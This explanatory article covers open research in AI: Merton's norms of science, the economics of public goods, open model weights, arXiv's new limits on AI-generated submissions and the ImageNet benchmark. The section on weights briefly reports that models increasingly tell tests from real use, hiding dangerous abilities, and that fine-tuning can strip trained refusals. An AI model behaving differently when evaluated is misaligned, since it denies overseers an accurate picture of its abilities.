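# Open scientific collaboration in AI: its norms, its institutions and the risks of openness

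## What open research is and in what sense it is a public good

Open research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of publishing papers, program code, data and trained models so that people with no tie to the authors can read, check and reuse them, usually free of charge. Much of the field works this way. Researchers post preprints (papers shared before or without peer review), compare systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and review one another's conference submissions without pay. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of code and models alongside papers as routine in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Companies take part as well as universities, and some publish work that their competitors then use.

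### The norms of science

Open research is much older than computing. *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), is its classic description and sets out four norms that scientists learn by example and enforce through approval and indignation. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by the evidence, regardless of the claimant's nationality, race or standing, and to open careers to anyone competent. Under "communism", which Merton put in quotation marks and later writers often call communalism, findings belong to the whole community. Disinterestedness means that researchers, whatever their private motives, must answer to expert colleagues who can check their results. Organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined it against evidence and logic.

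Under the norm of common ownership, discoverers give up control over their findings in exchange for recognition, the only kind of property in a discovery that the norms allow. Colleagues cite the work and may name it after the discoverer, as with Boyle's law. Credit goes to whoever was first, but it depends on publication, so ambitious researchers have a reason to disclose their findings. Merton therefore regarded priority disputes, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus, as a normal product of the system. Secrecy violates the norm, and the chemist Henry Cavendish, though admired for his talent, met some disapproval for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

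The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, explained why the reward goes to whoever makes a discovery first. An employer can see whether a researcher turns up and teaches, and pays a salary for that, but cannot measure the quality of thought behind a discovery, so any further reward has to depend on results. A second paper that repeats the first adds little beyond a check on it, so the first gets the reward. Competing to be first also causes problems. Among the failures of the research system, David lists researchers who will not share raw data and databases too poorly documented for others to use. Both are to be expected when researchers get credit for a finding but very little for tidying up the data afterwards.

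Scientists do not always live up to these norms. Merton's example is the manifesto that ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed in 1914, after which researchers on both sides of the war disparaged the enemy's science. He argued that people condemn national bias in science only because they already accept universalism. That may be right, but it lets breaches of the norm count as evidence for it as much as obedience does. Merton also held that common ownership of findings is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he noted that some scientists took out patents only to keep their work available to the public. AI research faces this conflict because the same laboratories publish research and sell products based on it.

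### The two tests of a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep other people from using. A published proof qualifies because a million people can use it at once and its author has no practical way to stop them. A loaf of bread does not, since eating it leaves less for others and its owner can easily withhold it. David quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1813 that a person who receives an idea from him takes nothing away, just as one who lights a taper at his "receives light without darkening me". The term does not imply approval or mean that a government must supply the good.

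Both tests are matters of degree. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), a study of the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, stresses that whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. A trained AI model, for example, comes close to being a public good if its developer posts the file for download. If the developer instead keeps the file on its own servers and charges for each use, access is more like a club membership, which the developer can end.

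### Why markets supply too little research

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that private companies would spend less on basic research than society should want. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) generalized the argument. Research is risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Research also produces information, which any buyer can reproduce at almost no cost and resell. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

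A small example with invented figures shows how these difficulties add up. Suppose that a program for cleaning training data would cost $90,000 to write. Two hundred research groups would each gain $600 from it, and another 800 groups would each gain $100. The total benefit is

200 × $600 + 800 × $100 = $200,000,

more than twice the cost. Yet no group will spend $90,000 to gain $600, so none of them writes the program for its own use.

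A company might write it and sell it. If it charged everyone the same price, it would earn the most at about $600, which would bring in $120,000 from the first 200 groups, compared with $100,000 from all the groups at $100. But buyers can pass copies on, and if more than 50 of those 200 groups get free copies from others, the company loses money. Perfect copy protection would prevent this, but the 800 other groups would still go without a program that could be given to them at no extra cost, and they would lose $80,000 of benefit. Arrow made the general point that people use too little information to the extent that its owner succeeds in charging for it. If a $90,000 grant paid for the program and it was then released free, all the groups could use it, for a total benefit of $200,000.

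The shortfall should be worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for more research. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. An inventor who then tries related metals has used that discovery and in principle owes something for it, as does anyone who builds on the inventor's findings. No workable patent law could keep track of these debts. He concluded that government or some other body not governed by profit has to fund research, and observed that universities, governments and private individuals already carried out most basic research. The National Academies' report on government support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), applied the same reasoning to that field.

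Companies nevertheless pay for a great deal of AI research and publish some of it, which the simple model does not predict. Nelson partly explained this in his original paper, where he argued that a company with many lines of business is more likely to be able to use a result that nobody planned. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) thought the whole approach too narrow, because showing that markets do a job badly does not explain why universities and scientific communities do it well. He also placed computer science among the fields in which researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in view. A basic finding in such a field can have commercial value immediately, so a company has reason both to fund it and to keep it secret. Nelson still thought that closing off basic science was harmful. Nobody can tell in advance which line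 of work will succeed, so progress needs many people trying different ones, and a patent on the underlying science lets its holder decide who may work on it.

### What use does exhaust

People can use a research result without using it up, but the means of producing and checking results are limited. In a chapter of *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Levine describes Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between ideas, the artifacts that record them (articles, databases, web pages) and the facilities that produce and store them (laboratories, libraries, computers). Ideas are pure public goods, but facilities can fill up and the people who work in them have limited time.

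Reviewers' time is the scarcest of these things in AI. Like a fishery, it is what economists call a common-pool resource: it is hard to fence off, and each use leaves less for others. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) recounts how two economists showed in the 1950s that boats fishing the same waters without a limit will take more than the stock can sustain, since each crew ignores how its catch affects the others. If every paper sent to a conference needs three reviews of four hours each, a thousand extra papers take 12,000 hours from volunteers. The people who submit those papers give none of that time unless the conference makes them review in turn. Under universalism, the organizers can turn papers away only for their quality, and judging quality takes reviewers' time. The moderators who screen preprints for a public server face a similar difficulty on a smaller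 scale.

The biologist Garrett Hardin, who named this pattern the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968, saw only two remedies, private ownership and government control. Hess and Ostrom object that he had assumed a pasture open to everyone. People who share a resource can also agree on who may use it and how much. But the agreement is itself a public good, and each of them would rather leave writing and enforcing it to somebody else.

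Computing power is scarce too, because a processor busy with one job cannot do another, but its owner can easily exclude other users. That makes it an ordinary private good, and it limits what openness can deliver. Tan and colleagues call large models "impure public goods" because they are useless to people who lack the machines and engineering skill to run them. They compare these models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything.

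### What can be open

In ordinary software, openness mostly concerns the code. An OECD paper on openness in AI explains that the term "open source" does not fully fit AI, which has many more parts. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, recommends asking separately whether each part is open. Different parts enable outsiders to do different things.

| What a developer publishes | What a stranger can do with it | Can the developer undo the release? |
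|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and try to repeat the results, given the skill and equipment | No. A retraction warns readers, but the copies and the knowledge remain |
| Code | Run the authors' program, look for errors and build on it | No, though the developer can stop maintaining it or put later versions under stricter terms |
| Data | Inspect what a system learned from and train other systems on it | Only in part. The host can take down the main copy, but earlier downloads survive |
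| Benchmark | Score any system on the same tasks and compare it with others | No. Its makers can write new tasks, and may have to once the answers turn up in training data |
| Weights | Run the finished model in private, study its inner workings, train it further and pass on the result | No |
| Full training record: data, code, settings, logs, intermediate versions and documentation | Look for the source of a behaviour in the training, or rebuild the model with one step changed, given enough computing power | No |

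An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its developer releases anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Developers and critics still dispute which downloadable models should be called "open source".

### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

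The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. At the start of training the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and shifts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, facts and programming, but this knowledge is spread across all of them and nobody can read it directly from the numbers.

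Training a leading model takes thousands of processors running for weeks or months, but the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and every copy is as good as the original. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Even a trillion weights fit on an ordinary hard disk, although running a model that large takes far more expensive machines.

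When a model runs as a service, each request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model altogether. A downloaded copy runs on the owner's machine without any connection to the developer, and the owner chooses which filters to install. The copy keeps any refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the owner can weaken or remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). Deleting the original from a website affects only people who have not yet downloaded it. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Llama, a family of models from Meta, is explicitly revocable, but revoking it erases no files and does little to restrain people whom no court can identify.

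This permanence is a large part of the appeal for honest users, since a company that builds on a downloaded model need not fear that the supplier will switch it off. Permanence also means that the developer has to find any danger before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this is becoming harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It also reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A company that runs a service can still add such safeguards after a late discovery, but it cannot add them to weights already in circulation.

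Published papers can't be recalled either, and scientists have lived with that for centuries. But a reader still needs skill and equipment to use a paper on a dangerous technique, whereas model weights can supply some of the skill. Much depends on what the model can do, and companies that disagree about restricting open weights agree that harmless ones are a public good. Other models are usually judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. By that measure, a model no more capable than those already available adds little risk. However, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and because nobody can withdraw a release, the baseline never falls.

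## The arXiv preprint server: free publication and the limits of volunteer moderation

Papers were the first part of AI research to become free to everyone. Researchers post a large share of them on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a public server for preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. It charges neither authors nor readers. By 12 March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions, according to its *Monthly Submissions* count. Authors decide when their work is ready, and a volunteer looks at it briefly before arXiv publishes it. This system coped with steady growth for three decades but is now under strain because language models can write a plausible paper in minutes.

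### How AI papers became free

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in August 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Physicists had long mailed one another drafts, and Joanne Cohn, a string theorist, had been emailing papers to a list of colleagues. Ginsparg automated this so that authors could submit papers and anyone could retrieve them. arXiv added a computer science section in 1998 and moved with Ginsparg to Cornell University in 2001.

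In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, one of machine learning's main journals, resigned together over its price. In an open letter, they complained that the publisher, Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120 for articles that could be made available to anyone over the internet. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling had recently founded. It was free online and let authors keep their copyright. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared a Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, who later chaired arXiv's computer science section when the AI-written papers arrived.

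The editors could leave because they and their colleagues already did most of the work, writing and reviewing the articles, while Kluwer owned the title and the subscriptions. But the new journal still reviewed papers before publishing them, which takes months. AI researchers came to use arXiv alongside free journals and conferences. They post a paper when they finish it, submit it for review at about the same time, and let colleagues judge it in the meantime.

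### From upload to announcement

A doctoral student submitting a first paper to arXiv registers and finds an endorser, an established arXiv author in the same field who will vouch for a newcomer. arXiv asks endorsers to check that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, but not that the results are right. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, the student then uploads the files, checks the PDF that the server makes from them, adds a title and abstract, and grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper. Clicking "Submit Article" at the end sets the date stamp.

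A paper submitted before 14:00 US Eastern time appears at 20:00 the same day, unless a moderator holds it back. According to *Availability of submissions*, however, arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, so a paper submitted on Thursday at 15:00 waits until Sunday night.

Some 300 experts moderate submissions without pay before arXiv posts them, Physics Today (2026) reported. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, told the magazine that a submission should be something a journal editor would send to a referee. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who once moderated high-energy astrophysics, spent about 30 seconds on each paper and could spare no more than half an hour a day. An author whose paper is turned down can appeal through the support portal. An appellate moderator then considers the paper and the original decision, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

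A moderator can tell in half a minute whether an author belongs to a research community, and for a long time that was a good guide to whether the paper was worth posting. Ginsparg called this check "career review" in an interview with Singh (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong would fail if its author showed no sign of knowing why physicists think he was right. Most papers that passed were posted without further checks.

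### Speed and the claim to be first

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It appeared on arXiv in June 2017, and the conference presentation followed that December. Other groups had six months to work with the idea before then, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

A preprint also gives its authors a dated claim to a discovery, which matters because under Merton's norms the credit goes to whoever publishes first. The date is hard to dispute because arXiv does not issue identifiers in advance or back-date them. Authors can correct a paper by posting a new version, but the earlier versions stay online with their dates. This record shows that the text existed on a given day, but not that the work is correct or that nobody else had the idea.

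A dispute in mathematics shows what can happen without such a record. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

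A preprint posted in the summer would have shown what Buckmaster and Alpöge had and when they had it. It would also have revealed the method to every competitor, which is a good reason to wait until a proof is finished. In November the two released a proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force at all. The date of that release does not settle who deserves credit for the method in September.

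### What early posting costs

Readers can accept a false result before anyone has checked it. In late 2024 *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Newspapers covered the paper and prominent economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

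Preprints also weaken anonymous review. Many AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but anyone can find the names on a preprint by searching for its title. There is good evidence that names influence reviewers. For *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin gave each paper at a computing conference to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. When names were visible, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors and 2.1 times as high for papers from top companies.

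*To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi et al., 2022) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers at two 2021 conferences, in which more than a third admitted to looking online for a paper they had been assigned. Others had come across the preprint by chance. At the larger conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, this happened with about 11% of papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest, so this exposure somewhat favours authors who are already well placed.

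It is less certain whether posting a preprint before review changes acceptance decisions. *De-anonymization of Authors through arXiv Submissions during Double-blind Review* (Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) studied 5,050 submissions to another leading conference and found that, among papers posted early, those by well-known authors were more likely to be accepted. As the paper notes, this is only a correlation, and well-known authors may simply write better papers. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar et al., 2023) tried to correct for such differences. It found at most a small benefit from early posting, which did not differ significantly between well-cited and little-cited authors. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which used to forbid posting preprints from a month before its deadlines until its decisions, dropped the ban in January 2024.

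### Submissions outgrow the moderators

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These figures come from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of arXiv's latest limits, which adds that the last of those months brought almost 9,000 support tickets. Both intervals show a doubling, but the first took eight years and the second took two. The average yearly growth is

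(20,569 ÷ 9,869)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 9.6% from 2016 to 2024, and

(40,363 ÷ 20,569)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 40% from 2024 to 2026.

At the older rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did. Growth is also speeding up. Singh's figure of 26,000 for September 2025 implies a rise of about 26% in the year to that month and 55% in the year after.

Some of the extra papers are good. AI tools also speed up programming, data analysis and writing for careful researchers, and arXiv lets authors use them if they disclose it. However, Boboris reports that many of the new submissions fall below arXiv's standards. Some have little content, and others cover only part of a study that researchers have split across several papers.

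Moderators could handle the volume if 30 seconds per paper were still enough. At that pace, 40,363 papers take 336 hours, or a little over an hour a month for each of 300 moderators. At ten minutes per paper, they take about 6,700 hours, or 22 hours a month for each moderator, and more in the busiest subjects. Ginsparg told Singh that skimming no longer works because a model can write a respectable abstract and fluent paragraphs around an argument with enormous gaps, which a moderator can find only by following the logic. He suspects that good prose, once evidence of good work, may now be evidence of poor work.

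### A year of new rules

arXiv first restricted the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would consider surveys of existing research and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported its explanation that hundreds of surveys were arriving every month, many of them little better than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also said that it was enforcing an old policy, under which moderators had admitted such papers only at their discretion. Even so, authors lost the main advantage of a preprint, since a position paper on a current dispute may now have to wait months for reviewers. The Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's own authors to post such papers there instead.

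Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was usually enough to post a first paper on arXiv. Since then, first-time authors have needed a personal endorsement from an established author in their field (Jones, 2026). Wijers attributed the change to the growing number of fraudulent submissions. Ginsparg had already seen how weak the old check was. A chatbot, asked how to publicize a new theory of the universe, produced a professional-looking paper in under five minutes and recommended registering with an institutional address. Requiring an endorsement closes that route, but it fits badly with universalism, because capable outsiders who know nobody in the field are judged partly on their lack of contacts.

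The next rule caused the most protest. Since 11 February, authors have had to supply a full English version of any paper in another language. Previously, an English abstract was enough. Only about 1% of submissions are not in English, yet the November blog post announcing the rule drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks. arXiv's administrators told Physics Today that this was record pushback. Much of it came from French mathematicians, who have a strong tradition of publishing in French. Critics said that the rule made speakers of other languages second-class participants, and several offered to moderate papers in those languages. Others suggested that moderators could run the translation software themselves.

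Verde replied that authors should control how their own work reads in translation. Wijers, who expected the rule to be temporary, argued that moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read and that English papers reach more people. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, predicted that the rule would bring in more foreign-language papers, since moderators could now assess them.

In May, Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors who do not check what a language model has written for them. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", as quoted by 404 Media, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Afterwards, the author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them. Sigurðsson described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026), in which authors can ask for reinstatement,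 arXiv requires prior review only in some cases, and it usually lifts the restriction after three reviewed papers. Co-authors normally share responsibility unless somebody added their names without permission.

Research integrity specialists supported the ban in principle but doubted that it could be enforced. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University pointed to a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others, which found nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025. If thousands of papers a year break the rule, arXiv's staff must either decide thousands of cases and appeals or punish so few authors that the rest have little to fear.

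The ban also catches only careless authors, because someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references can still submit a paper with no substance. arXiv runs software that flags suspect submissions, but Sigurðsson says such tools don't stay useful for long, because the models improve and authors adapt. Testing and deploying each new tool takes more work than finding one.

On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell after 25 years and became an independent nonprofit organization. Its moderators are still volunteers.

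### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit only two papers per calendar month, in any subject. They can also have no more than three submissions in process at once, a limit that 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, traces to 2024. Moderators could already slow down unusually prolific authors. Boboris explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and that the monthly cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Dietterich gave a further reason in a statement to Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media: a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up so much of the moderators' time that other people's work can wait days or weeks.

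The biologist Prachee Avasthi published the fullest objection a day later. Avasthi (2026) argues that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict them rather than every submitter in every subject. Submissions to its AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years, while those elsewhere have only doubled. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once now has to hold one back unless a colleague submits it. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time too, so an author can lose half a month's allowance through one volunteer's mistake. Avasthi also defends small papers, because a failed experiment or a single figure with its data may help somebody else long before a polished article would appear.

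The cap is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. Five colleagues who take turns submitting can post ten papers a month. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that paper mills can do it too.

Avasthi would prefer more automated checking, with faster handling for papers that include their data, code and a record of how the work was done. That would suit experiments, as well as mathematical proofs written in a form that a computer can verify. It would help less with essays and informal theoretical arguments, which leave no such record, and the tools would still have to be built and tested while submissions kept arriving. A limit on submissions per person is crude, but it is a common way to ration a scarce resource, and it can start immediately.

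Total submissions did not fall in the first month of arXiv's author cap. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence of the cap's effect, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

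The cap's effect may also depend on who is responsible for the growth in submissions, and people at arXiv have given different accounts. Ginsparg said in 2025 that the surge came mainly from new submitters, while Dietterich complained a year later about a prolific minority. A limit of two papers a month won't affect a newcomer with one paper to post. It can substantially slow the growth only if prolific authors now account for a large share of submissions and don't get others to submit for them.

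## The ImageNet challenge: shared data, tests and code

arXiv's moderators check whether a paper looks like research, not whether its results are right. A researcher who finds twenty new methods for recognizing images in one month has no time to rerun them all. Machine learning has a quick but partial answer to this: authors test their systems on the same benchmark and compare scores. The most influential benchmark was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs named the objects in photographs.

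### How a shared test works

The organizers of such a contest first publish training data, a large set of examples with the correct answers. Anyone may train a system on them by any method. The organizers also choose one score to judge every system and collect a second set of examples, the test set, whose answers they keep secret. Each team runs its finished system on the test examples and submits the system's answers. The organizers mark these and publish a ranking, or leaderboard.

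The organizers hide the test answers because a program that only memorized every training picture with its label would get all of those right and fail on any new picture. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends this procedure to other sciences, partly because outsiders with no stake in the result build the test. It also warns that a community can become preoccupied with the score.

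The method took hold in speech research in the United States. By the mid-1980s funders were wary of AI because researchers had promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation to win them back. In a programme that began in 1986, the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepared shared recordings, and Wayne judged the work by how well systems recognized the speech in them. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes one of the first datasets, TIMIT, for which 630 people read ten sentences each. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. From 1992 the institute ran similar contests for programs that search text.

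In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) credits much of the recent progress in AI to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on a common task. When all three are free and online, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and publish the result for the next team to improve. Donoho finds that progress is noticeably slower if any of the three is missing. He also suggests that some rival to today's neural networks might have done as well with the same billions in funding, since contests had already brought computers to human level at recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices with older methods.

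### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford, began ImageNet in 2006 to collect pictures for every noun in English. Li's team took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and searched the web for matching pictures. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries then checked the results through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

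The workers saw a batch of pictures with a definition and marked the ones that fitted it. Several people judged each picture, and the number depended on the category, because workers agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats. The organizers report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) that they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3%. This rate covers only whether the named object is in the picture. A photograph of a desk might also show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, but ImageNet has only one label for it.

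For the contest, the organizers chose 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them breeds of dog. From 2012 they supplied 1,281,167 training pictures, another 50,000 for teams to check their progress on, and 100,000 test pictures without labels. Because a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, each system could give five answers, and the organizers counted it as correct if one of them matched:

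top-5 error = test pictures for which all five answers are wrong ÷ all test pictures.

Even with five guesses allowed, a system could be marked wrong when all its answers were reasonable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of an image of a dog sitting in a street, for which a system guesses three dog breeds, a mailbox and a street sign. If the label is a fourth breed, the system gets no credit.

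### The 2012 contest

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 challenge with a neural network later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, so it got about 9,800 more of the 100,000 test pictures right. Many accounts give 15.3%, but the team reached that figure with extra training pictures.

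Earlier winners had relied on features that people designed, such as descriptions of the edges in a small patch of the picture. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole picture and combines their outputs over several layers. It learned the filters from the examples. It had 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

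Russakovsky and colleagues list the winning errors up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones shown here.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
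| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

These results fit only part of Donoho's argument. The best systems without neural networks had errors of 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2% in the first three years. The organizers changed some categories between years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a public contest with shared data was clearly not enough to improve the older methods much. It did make a better method hard to dismiss. Hsu writes that veteran researchers were unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the work in October 2012. A year later the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined.

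### Code that others could run

Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, and the 2012 paper gave the web address for downloading it. AlexNet's code was an extended version of this program. Google acquired the rights to the AlexNet code when it bought the three researchers' company. The Computer History Museum published the original code only in March 2025, after five years of negotiation, but other researchers had rebuilt AlexNet from the paper long before then. One rebuilt version came with Caffe, free software from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Oxford team that took second place in 2014 built its entry on Caffe.

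General-purpose tools made a larger difference. To train a network, a program has to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand and then write code to compute them quickly on a graphics card, and they had to redo much of this whenever they changed the design. With Theano, from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, the user described the network as a mathematical expression, and the software derived the formulas and produced the fast code. Google released TensorFlow, which works similarly, in 2015. In early 2017 Facebook released PyTorch, which runs each line as it reaches it, like an ordinary program, so mistakes are easier to find.

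All three are free, so a student can use the same tools as a large company. But someone has to keep them working as hardware changes, and this is another case of Arrow's problem, since every user benefits from maintenance and few will pay for it. The Montreal group announced in 2017 that it would stop developing Theano, now that companies were backing alternatives. Google and Facebook had their own reasons to pay for maintenance, including a supply of recruits who already knew their software. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, handed PyTorch to a foundation with several corporate members.

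Researchers with good tools can still choose not to publish the code behind a paper. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began asking authors to complete a checklist on their data, settings and code. It expected accepted papers to come with code but did not require it. Joelle Pineau, who led the effort, and colleagues later reported that about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. Some researchers had legitimate reasons to withhold code, such as a company owning it, and a strict rule would have kept their papers out.

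Encouraging researchers to share their work has still left large gaps in some fields. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on models that learn from satellite and aerial images and can be adapted to map crops, floods or forests. They found that 39% of the papers came with no weights. About half of those came with code, but anyone who wants to use such a model has to pay to train it again and may not get the same result.

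This field also lacks a common test. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and about a third used none of the ten most popular. Of 252 results that appeared in more than one paper, most agreed closely, but 47 differed by five points or more. In an extreme case, one paper reports a score of 30.1 for a model called CROMA at mapping cashew plantations, and another reports 62.2 on what looks like the same test. Language models extracted most of this information from the papers and people checked only part of it, so some of the counts may be slightly off. Corley and colleagues want conferences to require weights, code or a runnable test at submission wherever a paper's main claims rest on them, because reviewers cannot check what authors only promise to release.

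Missing code also makes old results hard to reproduce. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues compared models from a decade of research in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They could use published code for the neural networks, but for Fisher vectors, a leading method before AlexNet, they found no public program that matched the accuracy reported in 2012. Their own version fell 17% short of it.

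### Rebuilding the test

Recht and colleagues asked whether the high scores on ImageNet were partly an illusion. Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep the test set aside and use it only once. But most ImageNet papers reported scores on the 50,000 pictures whose labels were public, and researchers had adjusted their systems to those pictures for years.

To find out, the team made a new test set by following the original procedure. They took pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that dated from about the same period as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions and selected 10,000 pictures. Then they ran the old models on the new set. Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points when only its first answer counted. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five answers allowed, its loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

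The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, 64th on the old pictures, was 64th on the new ones, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

By this formula, a model that scored 78.3% on the old test should score 66.7% on the new one. The model that Recht and colleagues list at 78.3% scored 67.0%. The slope also helps to explain the fall in scores, because newer models lost slightly less than older ones. If researchers had been fitting their systems to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder, despite the care they had taken.

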